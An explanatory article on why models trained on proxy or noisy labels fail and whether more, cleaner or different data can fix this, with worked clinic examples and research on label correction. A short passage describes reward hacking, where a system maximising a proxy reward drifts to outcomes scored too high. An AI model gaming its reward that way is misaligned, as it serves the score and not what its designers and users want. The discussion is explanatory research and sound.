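# Whether better data can correct failures caused by predicting the wrong thing

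## What a model learns when its labels differ from what its users want to know

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called a model learns to make predictions from examples. Each example pairs information about a case (its features) with a recorded answer (its label). A hospital might use a patient's age, diagnoses and past bills as features and the following year's bill as the label. Training adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the labels. The hospital then uses the model to predict the next bill for patients whose bill is not yet known.

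The hospital may want to know which patients will be sickest, and use their bills instead because the billing department already has them. The quantity that users want to know is the target. A proxy label records a different quantity, used in place of the target because it is available. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples: cost of care for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's review for job performance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of schools using graduation as a proxy for academic success. Using a proxy can do harm. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) recounts the case of a US algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting spending, where Black patients had more chronic conditions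 than white patients with the same risk score.

When such a model fails, people often look for better data, but they disagree about whether that can work. Some think enough good data will correct the failure, while others think no amount of data for the wrong question can. An intermediate view is that a small set of labels for the real target may correct a model that has learned mostly from proxies. Judging these views requires a fairly exact account of what a model learns from its labels.

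### What training converges to

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) introduces prediction with the task of telling the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The method is to count the males and females with each number of rings and predict whichever sex is more common, which gives "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. No other rule based on rings makes fewer mistakes, but this one still makes many because rings carry little information about sex. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the proportions at each ring count, but it would not make the rings more informative.

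The same reasoning works for quantities such as bills. Write x for the features of a case, Y for its label and f(x) for the model's prediction. A common measure of failure is the squared error, (Y − f(x))², averaged over all cases. Take the cases that share the same features x, and call their average label m(x). Shalizi (2019), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, shows that the average squared error among these cases splits into two parts:

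average of (Y − f(x))² = variance of Y around m(x) + (m(x) − f(x))²

The variance does not depend on the prediction. The other part is zero when f(x) = m(x), so the best prediction of the label is the average label given the features.

The model has to estimate m(x) from data. If n independent cases share the same features, the squared error of their average label as an estimate of m(x) is roughly the variance divided by n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With finely graded features, hardly any two cases match exactly, so a method must also use the labels of similar cases. Stone proved in 1977 that some methods still converge to m(x) as the data grow, for any distribution of the data with finite variance. Statisticians call this convergence consistency. *Recursive Estimation of Conditional Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2023) lists among these methods nearest neighbours, which predicts the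 average label of the most similar past cases. A real model with a finite dataset may fall well short of m(x), so the limit is a generous assumption about what more data can do.

Users, however, want the target, Y*. Call its average among cases with features x m*(x). The same algebra gives

average of (Y* − f(x))² = variance of Y* around m*(x) + (m*(x) − f(x))²

Training on labels has driven f(x) to m(x). The remaining error is the variance, which no model with these features could remove, plus the average of (m(x) − m*(x))² over all cases. That average does not depend on the number of training examples, so more examples of the same kind cannot reduce it.

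The difference m(x) − m*(x) is the average of Y − Y* among cases with features x, so it disappears only if the label errors cancel among cases that look alike to the model. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) derives the corresponding result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation. If the label errors are unrelated to the features and the target, regression on the proxy recovers the right line. If they are related to either, the estimate stays wrong however large the sample, and the paper gives a lower bound on the extra error. In its practical example, a survey records who has been diagnosed with diabetes, but a clinic wants to know who has the disease. People without health insurance are less likely to have their diabetes diagnosed, so a model that learns from diagnoses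 will understate their risk.

### An invented example

In an invented example, two groups of patients have the same illnesses with the same severity. The first group has easy access to care and spends $1,000 per illness, while the second spends $700. A clinic wants to help the sickest patients first, but it trains a model to predict spending from a patient's group and number of illnesses. A patient in the second group with five illnesses spends $3,500, and a patient in the first group with four illnesses spends $4,000. The model predicts both figures correctly and therefore ranks the healthier patient higher. The patient in the second group would need a sixth illness, which would raise their spending to $4,200, to move ahead.

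Suppose billing clerks also make random mistakes, which follow a bell curve and typically put a bill off by 500 dollars in either direction. With only four bills of each kind, each of the two averages would be off by about 250 dollars, and the mistakes would by chance put the sicker patient first about one time in thirteen. With 100 bills of each kind, each average would be off by only about 50 dollars, and this would almost never happen. A million records would make the wrong order even more certain, because averaging removes the random billing errors but not the difference of 300 dollars per illness.

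We can measure the remaining error on a common scale of need by valuing every illness at 1,000 dollars for every patient. The patient with five illnesses then has a target of 5,000 dollars and a prediction of 3,500, while the prediction for the other patient is exact. If the population has equal numbers of these two kinds of patient, the average of (m(x) − m*(x))² is 1,125,000, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 1,060 dollars.

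A test on new bills would not reveal the problem, since the model predicts bills well. Mhasawade and colleagues describe this masking as a general difficulty with biased proxies, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, regard the mechanism as harder to detect than other routes to algorithmic bias. A high correlation between label and target does not rule out the problem either, since spending in the invented clinic rises with illness in both groups. According to *proxymate* (2026), even a strongly correlated proxy can make statistical estimates systematically wrong, with confidence intervals that misstate the uncertainty.

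### Four sources of failure

The clerks' mistakes are label noise, meaning random error that doesn't depend on a case's features once its true value is known. For amounts of money, errors in both directions cancel and m(x) equals m*(x). Errors in yes-or-no labels cancel less neatly, because a true "yes" can only be changed to a "no". If clerks flip one label in ten at random, a set of cases in which 80 percent are truly "yes" will have 74 percent labelled "yes", and a set with 60 percent will have 58 percent. The probabilities move towards a half but stay in the same order.

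The difference in spending per illness is label bias, a systematic difference between label and target that varies with the features or the group. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define it as a difference between one group and the rest in the probability that label and target agree. They stress that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because the data may not contain the target. Proxy labels are one source of label bias, and the one social scientists have in mind when they ask about construct validity, or whether a measurement captures the intended concept. Li and colleagues distinguish this source from measuring the right quantity less accurately for some groups than for others. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white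 patients. A model trained on those readings has labels for the right quantity that are less accurate for some patients than for others.

A label can also differ from the target because someone acted on the case. In child welfare, an agency may record whether a family is the subject of a new report within six months. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) takes the target to be the risk of a new report if the agency does not investigate. If the agency did investigate, the investigation and any services that followed may have changed the outcome. The record is still accurate, but it shows what happened after an investigation rather than what would have happened without one.

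A model can fail even when every label is correct and records the target. In another invented example, a model learns to sort photographs of ripe and unripe tomatoes, but the grower photographed all the ripe ones in afternoon sun and all the unripe ones in the morning. "Red means ripe" and "warm light means ripe" fit the training pictures equally well. The link between warm light and ripeness is a spurious correlation, a relation between feature and label that holds in the training data but fails where people use the model. The data determine m(x) only for combinations of features that occur in them, and they include no red tomato in morning light. Any method has to fill in the missing cases, so the choice of method, rather than the data, decides which rule the model follows. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), a design for a university course, accordingly treats misleading correlations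 separately from poor proxies.

The last source is the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises, which affects what the model does even when the labels are perfect. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the rule for the best yes-or-no prediction depends on the penalty that the designer assigns to each kind of mistake. If a missed illness and a false alarm carry equal penalties, the model should predict "ill" when the probability of illness is at least one half. If the penalty for a missed illness is nine times as large, the model should predict "ill" when the probability is at least one tenth. A designer who sets equal penalties when one mistake is worse for the users gets a model with the wrong threshold for them.

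The problem is worse for systems that choose actions or produce outputs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that what a designer wants is too complex to write down exactly, so the system maximises a proxy reward instead. One way to build such a reward is to fit a neural network to people's choices between outcomes. The result can resemble a proxy label, but while a predictor reproduces the gap between label and target in whatever cases it is given, a system that searches for high scores tends to end up at outcomes where the score is too high. Researchers call this reward hacking.

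### Five meanings of "better data"

"Better data" can mean several different things, the simplest of which is more examples. More examples bring f(x) closer to m(x), which helps when m(x) is close to m*(x) but may do harm otherwise. Li and colleagues tested this on US census records in which the label was an income above 50,000 dollars. They simulated a target by relabelling randomly chosen women as positive until women and men had the same share of positives. A selection method then chose up to 200 cases to label, one at a time. It favoured cases that the model was unsure about and cases likely to narrow the gap between women and men in the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that a model identifies. As the data grew, the gap in accuracy between the sexes narrowed when measured against the recorded labels but widened, to the disadvantage of women, when measured against the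 simulated target. The gap in true positive rates against the simulated target also widened. Because Li and colleagues constructed this target themselves, the experiment shows that the effect can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. They found the same pattern for offensive language on Twitter with labels from actual raters, but there they had picked the most biased rater for each post as a worst case.

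Adding features, unlike adding examples, changes both m(x) and m*(x), and can reduce the part of the target that no model could predict before. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that, in the limit, an extra feature never hurts if label and target differ only by independent noise. An extra feature can hurt under label bias, and the paper's example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for offending. If two people have the same arrest record but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there detect more of them. If the neighbourhood has little influence on offending, living there should raise the prediction of future arrests and lower the prediction of future offences. A model trained on arrests raises its prediction for that person even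 when it is used to estimate future offences.

The same thing happens in the invented clinic. If the clinic withholds the patient's group from the model, and both groups are equally common at every number of illnesses, the model predicts 850 dollars per illness for everybody. It then predicts 4,250 dollars for a patient with five illnesses and 3,400 for a patient with four, so it correctly ranks the sicker patient higher. Giving the model each patient's past spending would undo this, because past spending reveals the group.

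More accurate labels of the same quantity help when the original labels recorded the right thing with errors. An audit of the bills would remove the clerks' mistakes, and a better oximeter would remove the bias against patients with darker skin. But the audit would not change the bill of 3,500 dollars, because that bill is correct. For the tomatoes, the natural remedy is wider coverage of cases. Some pictures of ripe tomatoes in morning light and unripe ones in the afternoon would show which rule is wrong, whereas a million more pictures taken on the old schedule would not. In the clinic, recruiting more patients from the second group would only make the estimate of 700 dollars per illness more precise.

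The remaining option is to collect labels of a different quantity. The clinic could follow up its patients and record how ill they are a year later. This replaces m(x) with another function, which is m*(x) if the new label is the target. If the new label is another proxy, the outcome depends on which proxy it is. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that evaluating a model on a single proxy as if it were the target is brittle for this reason.

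Replacing bills with health measurements as the label changes both the data and the prediction task. An engineer can say that better data fixed the model, and a critic can say that the model failed until somebody changed the question, but they differ only in how they describe the same event. If the label stays the same, the dispute is about more than wording, because adding more bills, however accurate, still leaves the clinic with patients in the wrong order. Correcting that order requires information about how bills relate to illness. This may come from a modest number of gold labels, which record the target itself or come as close to it as possible, or from outside knowledge. For example, Mikhaeil and colleagues used public health research on how common diabetes is to adjust a model that had only diagnoses to learn from. How much of this information a given task requires, and whether anyone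 can obtain it for a target such as offending, which leaves no complete record, are factual questions.

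## The case for better data: label errors that average out or can be corrected

People who expect better data to fix most failures point to the poor quality of real datasets. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) cites estimates that about 5 percent of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, and notes that even ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, contains errors. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites rates between 8 and 38.5 percent. On this view, most systematic failures come from data that are too scarce, too dirty or too narrow, and developers should focus on improving data rather than on new algorithms.

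The computer scientist Andrew Ng launched a campaign for better data in 2021, called data-centric AI. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, refer to it when they argue that even the most advanced algorithms can make inaccurate predictions if they learn from dirty data. Nguyen and colleagues add that repairing a dataset helps every model later trained on it, while an algorithm that tolerates errors helps only the model that uses it. Some scholars also recommend giving a model every available feature. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that this does no harm in the limit if the label errors are independent noise. Others recommend more varied examples, and usually cite the success of models trained on captioned images. Of these arguments, the one about dirty labels has the most complete theory.

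### When random errors change the decision

Take labels that can only be "yes" or "no", and let η(x) be the probability that a case with features x is truly a "yes". Suppose that a clerk records a true "no" as a "yes" with probability ρ0 and a true "yes" as a "no" with probability ρ1. Suppose also that these flip rates are the same for all cases of a class, whatever their features. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the share of recorded "yes" labels by adding two parts. True "yes" cases that the clerk records correctly contribute (1 − ρ1)η(x), and true "no" cases that the clerk flips contribute ρ0(1 − η(x)). The sum simplifies to

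recorded probability = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)η(x) + ρ0

The estimates of a model trained on the recorded labels approach this probability as its data grow. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) obtains the same relation for the estimates of a trained neural network.

When η = 0.6, the best single prediction is "yes". If both flip rates are 0.2, the recorded probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.56, which is still above one half, so the best prediction is still "yes". Equal flip rates below one half never move a probability from one side of one half to the other. The noise does slow learning, because the recorded share now differs from one half by 0.06 instead of 0.1. It therefore takes nearly three times as many records to see which side it is on, but more data of the same kind fully solves this problem.

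If ρ0 is 0.1 and ρ1 is 0.3, clerks miss true "yes" cases more often than they record false ones. A true probability of 0.6 then becomes a recorded probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.46, and the model predicts "no". As with the clinic's bills, more records only make the mistake more certain. With 100 records, the share of "yes" labels would still exceed one half by chance about one time in five, but with 10,000 it practically never would. Only cases with true probabilities between 0.5 and about 0.67 are predicted wrongly because of the flipped labels, and the order of the cases doesn't change as long as the two flip rates add up to less than one. A clinic that ranks patients and treats as many as it can would therefore lose nothing with unlimited records, but one that treats everyone above a fixed probability would turn away some people it should have treated.

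### Undoing flips at known rates

Anyone who knows the flip rates can reverse the calculation. Subtracting ρ0 from 0.46 and dividing by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 gives 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6, the true probability. Lowering the threshold for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.4 has the same effect on decisions, because a true probability of one half appears in the records as 0.4.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) built the correction into training. Training reduces a loss, a penalty that depends on the prediction and the label. Let L(yes) be the penalty for a prediction if the label is "yes", and L(no) the penalty if it is "no". The corrected penalty, which *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) restates, combines the two. Suppose 30 percent of true "yes" cases are recorded as "no", and 10 percent of true "no" cases are recorded as "yes". The corrected penalty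 is then 1.5 × L(yes) − 0.5 × L(no) for a recorded "yes", and about 1.17 × L(no) − 0.17 × L(yes) for a recorded "no". A true "yes" case has a 70 percent chance of the first penalty and a 30 percent chance of the second, which averages to exactly L(yes). For a true "no" case, the average is L(no). Over many records, training therefore minimises the same quantity as with clean labels.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the method to any fixed number of classes. It uses a table, or matrix, of the probabilities that each true class is recorded as each possible class, and inverts this matrix to get the corrected penalties. The inversion fails if the recorded labels don't contain enough information to distinguish the true classes. Even when it works, it magnifies chance errors in the estimates. If the flip rates add up to 0.4, matching the precision of clean labels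 takes up to about three times as many records, and if they add up to 0.9, it can take a hundred times as many.

Finding the flip rates is the harder problem. Zhang and colleagues show that noisy records alone do not determine them, because different combinations of flip rates and true probabilities can produce identical data. Suppose the recorded probability of "yes" ranges from 0.1 for some cases to 0.7 for others. The clerks might have flipped 10% of "no" answers and 30% of "yes" answers, with true probabilities ranging from 0 to 1. Or they might have made no errors, with true probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. A case with a recorded probability of 0.46 should count as a "yes" under the first account, where its true probability is 0.6, but as a "no" under the second, where its true probability is 0.46. More records from the same clerks cannot show which account is right.

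An added assumption can make it possible to estimate the flip rates. If the analyst knows that some cases, called anchor points, are certainly "yes", the share of "no" labels among them equals ρ1. Zhang and colleagues instead assume a particular mathematical form for how the features differ between classes. Under that assumption, and if no feature is a linear combination of the others, their estimates of the flip rates and the true probabilities converge to the correct values as the number of records grows. Checking a random sample of records against gold labels would give the rates more directly.

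### Errors that depend on the features

The correction uses one pair of flip rates for everybody. If the rates vary with the features, the same formula holds with ρ0(x) and ρ1(x) in place of ρ0 and ρ1. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that, in this general case, the harm depends on which cases are mislabeled as well as how many. For each combination of features, the analyst would have to work out three numbers, the true probability and the two flip rates, from the recorded probability alone.

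In the earlier example of diabetes records, suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of patients in two equally large groups have the disease and that nobody receives a false diagnosis. Doctors miss 10 percent of cases among insured patients and 40 percent among uninsured patients, so the recorded probabilities are 0.54 and 0.36. An analyst who knows only that doctors miss a quarter of cases overall would divide both figures by 0.75 and get 0.72 and 0.48. This correction overstates the risk for insured patients, still understates it for uninsured patients, and leaves the ratio between the two groups unchanged. If the analyst knew the rate for each group, the same formula would return 0.6 for both. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* provides a version of the corrected penalty for flip rates that vary from case to case, but it requires those rates as an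 input. They have to come from outside the records, for example from blood tests on a sample of patients in each group.

Two numbers can therefore describe the effect of label noise, whereas label bias looks just like a real relation between the features and the target.

### Several labels for each case

Collecting several labels for each case and taking the majority can reduce label errors even when the flip rates are unknown. Suppose again that clerks miss 30 percent of true "yes" cases and wrongly record 10 percent of true "no" cases as "yes", and that several clerks label every case independently. The majority of three clerks misses about 22 percent of the true "yes" cases and gets about 3 percent of the true "no" cases wrong. Among cases with η = 0.6, the share labelled "yes" rises from 0.46 to 0.48. With five clerks it reaches 0.506, which is above one half, so the model's prediction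 changes to the correct one.

The calculation assumes that each clerk is right more often than not and that the clerks make their mistakes independently. If a case is so misleading that each clerk has only a 40 percent chance of labelling it correctly, the majority of five is right only 32 percent of the time, and adding more clerks lowers that figure further. Adding clerks also doesn't remove a bias they all share.

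Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that combining labels can achieve something that unlimited single labels cannot. The number of mistakes is a poor loss for training because it usually stays the same when a prediction shifts slightly, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Training therefore minimises a smoother substitute, but the model that minimises the substitute may not make the fewest mistakes.

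In one of Cheng and Duchi's examples, a model must rank three or more items, and each label records which of two items somebody preferred. They show that no convex substitute (roughly, a bowl-shaped one, the kind that training can minimise reliably) guarantees the right ranking, even with infinite data, if it uses one comparison at a time. The solution is to collect several comparisons for each case and combine them before training. For each item, the method calculates what share of the item's losses were to each rival. An item's score is the sum of its shares of the other items' losses. A model that predicts these scores with the smallest squared error converges to the right ranking if each case has at least as many comparisons as items.

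The same paper shows that when the assumed form of the model is slightly wrong, training on combined labels can produce the best classifier, while training on raw labels would produce a worse one. These results strongly support the data-centred view because they come from changing the labels. But in these theorems, the "right" answer is defined by the distribution of the labels. If most people who compare two items prefer the wrong one, the method will reproduce their preference.

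### Automatic cleaning

Asking several people to label everything is expensive, so researchers have developed programs that find and repair wrong labels. Myrtakis and colleagues tried to find wrong labels by measuring how strongly each training example affects the model, and compared several such measures. The best was an example's influence on the model's error on that same example, which reliably found random mislabelling when more than a tenth of the labels were wrong. None of the measures could detect anomalous examples, such as pictures from a different dataset.

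Nguyen and colleagues' program, Relabeler, also corrects the labels. It first sets aside examples whose labels disagree with those of the most similar examples. It then trains a model on the rest and returns any set-aside example whose label matches the model's prediction. For each example still set aside, it scores candidate labels by multiplying the probability that the candidate is correct, given the example's features, by the probability that the labelling process would have turned that candidate into the recorded label. It keeps the candidate with the highest score.

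The researchers tested Relabeler on standard collections of images, text and code after corrupting 20 or 40 percent of the labels, with errors that depended on the features. It reduced the error rate in the labels from 40 to 7.5 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 40 to 14 percent on news articles. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the share of wrong labels rose slightly, from 20 to 20.3 percent, and only 38 percent of Relabeler's changes were correct. The gain on computer code was also negligible when 20 percent of the labels were corrupted. Even the successful repair of the news labels raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on them only modestly, from 71.2 to 75.5 percent.

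Deliberately corrupted labels may be easier to repair than the mistakes of real labelling systems. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same research group, tested this with labels from automatic annotation systems, including language models. Its program, CANOLA, estimates the matrix of flip rates from examples that it classifies as clean. It trains a model to predict the true labels, so that applying the matrix to the predictions reproduces the recorded labels. Once training is stable, it gradually blends the model's predictions into the labels. On average this removed about a quarter of the errors. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels in five of the eighteen tests, along with the results of two rival programs. DOCTA takes a vote among similar examples, and SIDYP refines candidate labels drawn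 from similar examples.

| Data and source of labels | Before | CANOLA | DOCTA | SIDYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, automatically generated rules | 44.1 | 16.4 | 33.6 | 29.8 |
| News articles, language model | 19.0 | 16.3 | 22.1 | 29.9 |
| Yahoo questions, language model | 40.0 | 35.9 | 48.4 | 41.2 |
| Medical images of organs, language model | 76.2 | 66.9 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| Clothing photographs, real-world errors | 38.3 | 28.5 | 35.5 | 32.5 |

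The two programs compared with CANOLA increased the number of errors in news articles labelled by a language model. Programs that correct labels in this way assume that similar examples usually have the same correct label and that only a minority of them are mislabelled. When a language model misreads a whole category of organ images in the same way, the images most similar to a mislabelled one are mislabelled too. That may be why CANOLA removed almost two thirds of the errors in one set of news labels but only an eighth of those in the organ images.

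Cleaning is more reliable when something other than the labels can expose an error. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to collect measurements from published papers of how certain crystals respond to voltage. Of 112 values their pipeline accepted from three papers, 30 were defective. Simple checks, mostly based on which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of the 30 without reference data. In a separate benchmark with known errors, all the checks together found 81 percent of them, and a model trained on the cleaned data came within about 3 percent of the accuracy of one trained on error-free data. In the uncleaned data, 89 percent of the twenty largest values were errors, which matters to anyone using a model to search for the best material.

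Many records in the crystal data also lacked the measurement conditions, such as temperature or whether the crystal was clamped, so records from different conditions looked identical. Manoj and colleagues conclude that this missing context becomes the main limit once wrong values have been dealt with. Cleaner labels could not solve this problem, but more features would help, which still fits the data-centred view.

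### Equally accurate labels with different errors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI directly tested whether the share of wrong labels or their pattern matters more. They were studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small language model label a dataset and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the small model scores 60 percent, and the large one would score 90 percent with correct labels, a student that scores 75 percent has recovered half the gap.

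Students usually outperformed their supervisors. On a range of language tasks, a GPT-4 student recovered about half the gap from labels of roughly GPT-2 quality. The large model had already learned a lot from ordinary text, so even poor labels could show it which of its abilities the task required. Students recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

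Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of error patterns by training simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for science questions. In one version, the supervisor could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. In another version, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the supervisor's labels. The student then came close to the accuracy of the supervisor before the flips, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

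They repeated the comparison with full language models and several sets of labels, all with the same error rate. One set contained the small model's own mistakes and another contained random flips. In others, the wrong labels fell on the longest questions, the shortest ones, those a well-trained large model was least sure about, or those it confidently got right. The results differed widely. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. With the small model's mistakes, they often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes. Students learned the errors much faster when they fell on the longest questions, which is an easy rule to pick up.

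In the most extreme version, every question came with a sentence that revealed the supervisor's answer. The student could match the supervisor's labels perfectly by copying that sentence, and the average share of the gap it recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions had raised this share to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but here raised it only to about 0.05.

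Burns and colleagues also tried a loss function designed to tolerate label noise, but it gave no improvement over ordinary training, as the theory would suggest, since a small model's mistakes depend on features of the question. More labels from the same supervisor would not have helped in the long run either. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited training data should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. The students did well partly because their training was short. This evidence comes from 2023 models and mostly from synthetic errors, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. The comparison between random and systematic errors relies on a simpler argument and should hold more widely.

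### Wrong answers in the training of reasoning models

The same distinction matters for reasoning models, language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program called a verifier rewards those whose final answer matches an answer key, and training makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. The verifier may reject a correct answer because of unusual notation, or the answer key may be wrong.

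*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) examines verifier errors. If these are random, the flip-rate formula applies to the rewards. With flip rates of 0.1 for wrong solutions and 0.3 for correct ones, a correct solution earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. Correct solutions still earn more, so training moves in the right direction, though with a weaker signal. An error in the answer key does not average out, because every correct solution to that problem earns nothing, every solution that matches the key's wrong answer earns the full reward, and further attempts repeat the error.

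*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that performance declined by up to 11.4 percent as the share of wrong answers in the training data increased. With one attempt per problem, a model trained entirely on wrong answers did about as well as the untrained base model on MATH-500, a set of comparatively easy problems. It did worse than the base model when both had more attempts, and on harder competition problems it did worse at nearly every number of attempts. Rewarding a model only for formatting its answer correctly gave better results than rewarding it for matching wrong answers.

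Other researchers have reported much greater tolerance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable verifiers, cites *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues, which found gains from rewards with little or no connection to correctness. It also cites *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu and colleagues, which attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, meaning that models had already seen the test problems in earlier training. If a model has memorized the solutions, almost any reward may lead it to produce them, and its improvement reveals little about whether it can learn from bad answers. The results with many attempts per problem also weaken the more optimistic reading, because they suggest that a small gain on the first attempt can hide a loss of ability. Studies that describe their data as equally "noisy" may also be testing different things, because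 a verifier that errs at random may not do the same damage as a consistently wrong answer key.

The corrections developed for classification do not transfer easily to wrong answer keys. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a matrix of flip rates requires a fixed list of classes, but a math problem has unlimited possible wrong answers. Another common technique is to trust the examples a model fits most easily, but in training on answer keys those are not necessarily the useful ones. The paper presents its own method for handling wrong answer keys as a first exploration of the problem.

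## The case that data cannot help: accurate labels for the wrong question

Methods for cleaning and correcting labels assume that the labels were meant to record the target and that some were recorded wrongly. Philosophers of science and fairness researchers object that many labels are accurate records of something else. A hospital can count every death correctly and still train a model that misjudges which patients are in danger. On this view, more records or more careful checks would only improve the model's predictions of death, when the hospital wanted to predict danger.

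### Construct validity

The objection has its roots in psychological testing. An employer who uses a test to select workers can compare the scores with the workers' later output, which psychologists call a criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with qualities for which no criterion is fully adequate. Hours since the last meal, for example, are a poor definition of an animal's hunger because hunger also depends on how much energy the animal has used. A psychiatrist's rating may be no better than the test it is meant to check. In one example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter.

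Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking how a test's scores relate to many other measures instead. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Testing more students would not settle which, but other kinds of evidence can. In the example, the scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

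In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought these ideas to computing. They distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. Random errors in reading a ruler average out, but errors in the heights people give on dating websites do not, because both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more.

Socioeconomic status is harder to measure than height because nobody can observe it directly. Suppose that a researcher uses income as a stand-in. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, and four of them show most clearly what could go wrong:

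- Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct. Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation, so a rich artist with a low income gets too low a score.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated. Income would agree only partly with an index that also includes wealth and education, and the people on whom the two disagree would show what income misses.
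- Discriminant validity is the absence of relations that the construct does not explain. Status has some relation to gender, but a measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be measuring gender.
- Predictive validity is the ability to predict other things that have a known relation to the construct and did not go into the measure, such as what people buy.

Researchers now apply the same scheme to language models that grade text, as in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).

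Predictive validity is easy to confuse with the usual test in machine learning, which checks whether a model predicts the labels of new cases. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the score on such a test is a good estimate of the model's average error on the labels if the test cases are independent of the model, come from the same population and are numerous enough. Any conclusion about a wider construct needs further assumptions, which a larger test set does not supply. Agreement between models can also mislead. COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and that this agreement would hide their shared flaw.

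Correct records can produce a wrong answer even for a monthly wage. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a one-month period that began when the person applied. Human Rights Watch reported that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefits as a result. The mistake was in how the system turned correctly recorded payments into a monthly income. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers could have noticed this mistake by checking whether the result depended on the starting date.

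### Tal's argument from equal care

A stronger version of the objection applies even when the label seems to be exactly what users want. Tal (2023) develops it in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, using a case from the mid-1990s. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team that built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat as outpatients. The label was whether the patient died. Caruana's neural network predicted this label well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 percent of the time.

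A second program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The likely reason, according to doctors, is that they knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that relied on the model would have given asthmatics low priority for the intensive care they needed to survive.

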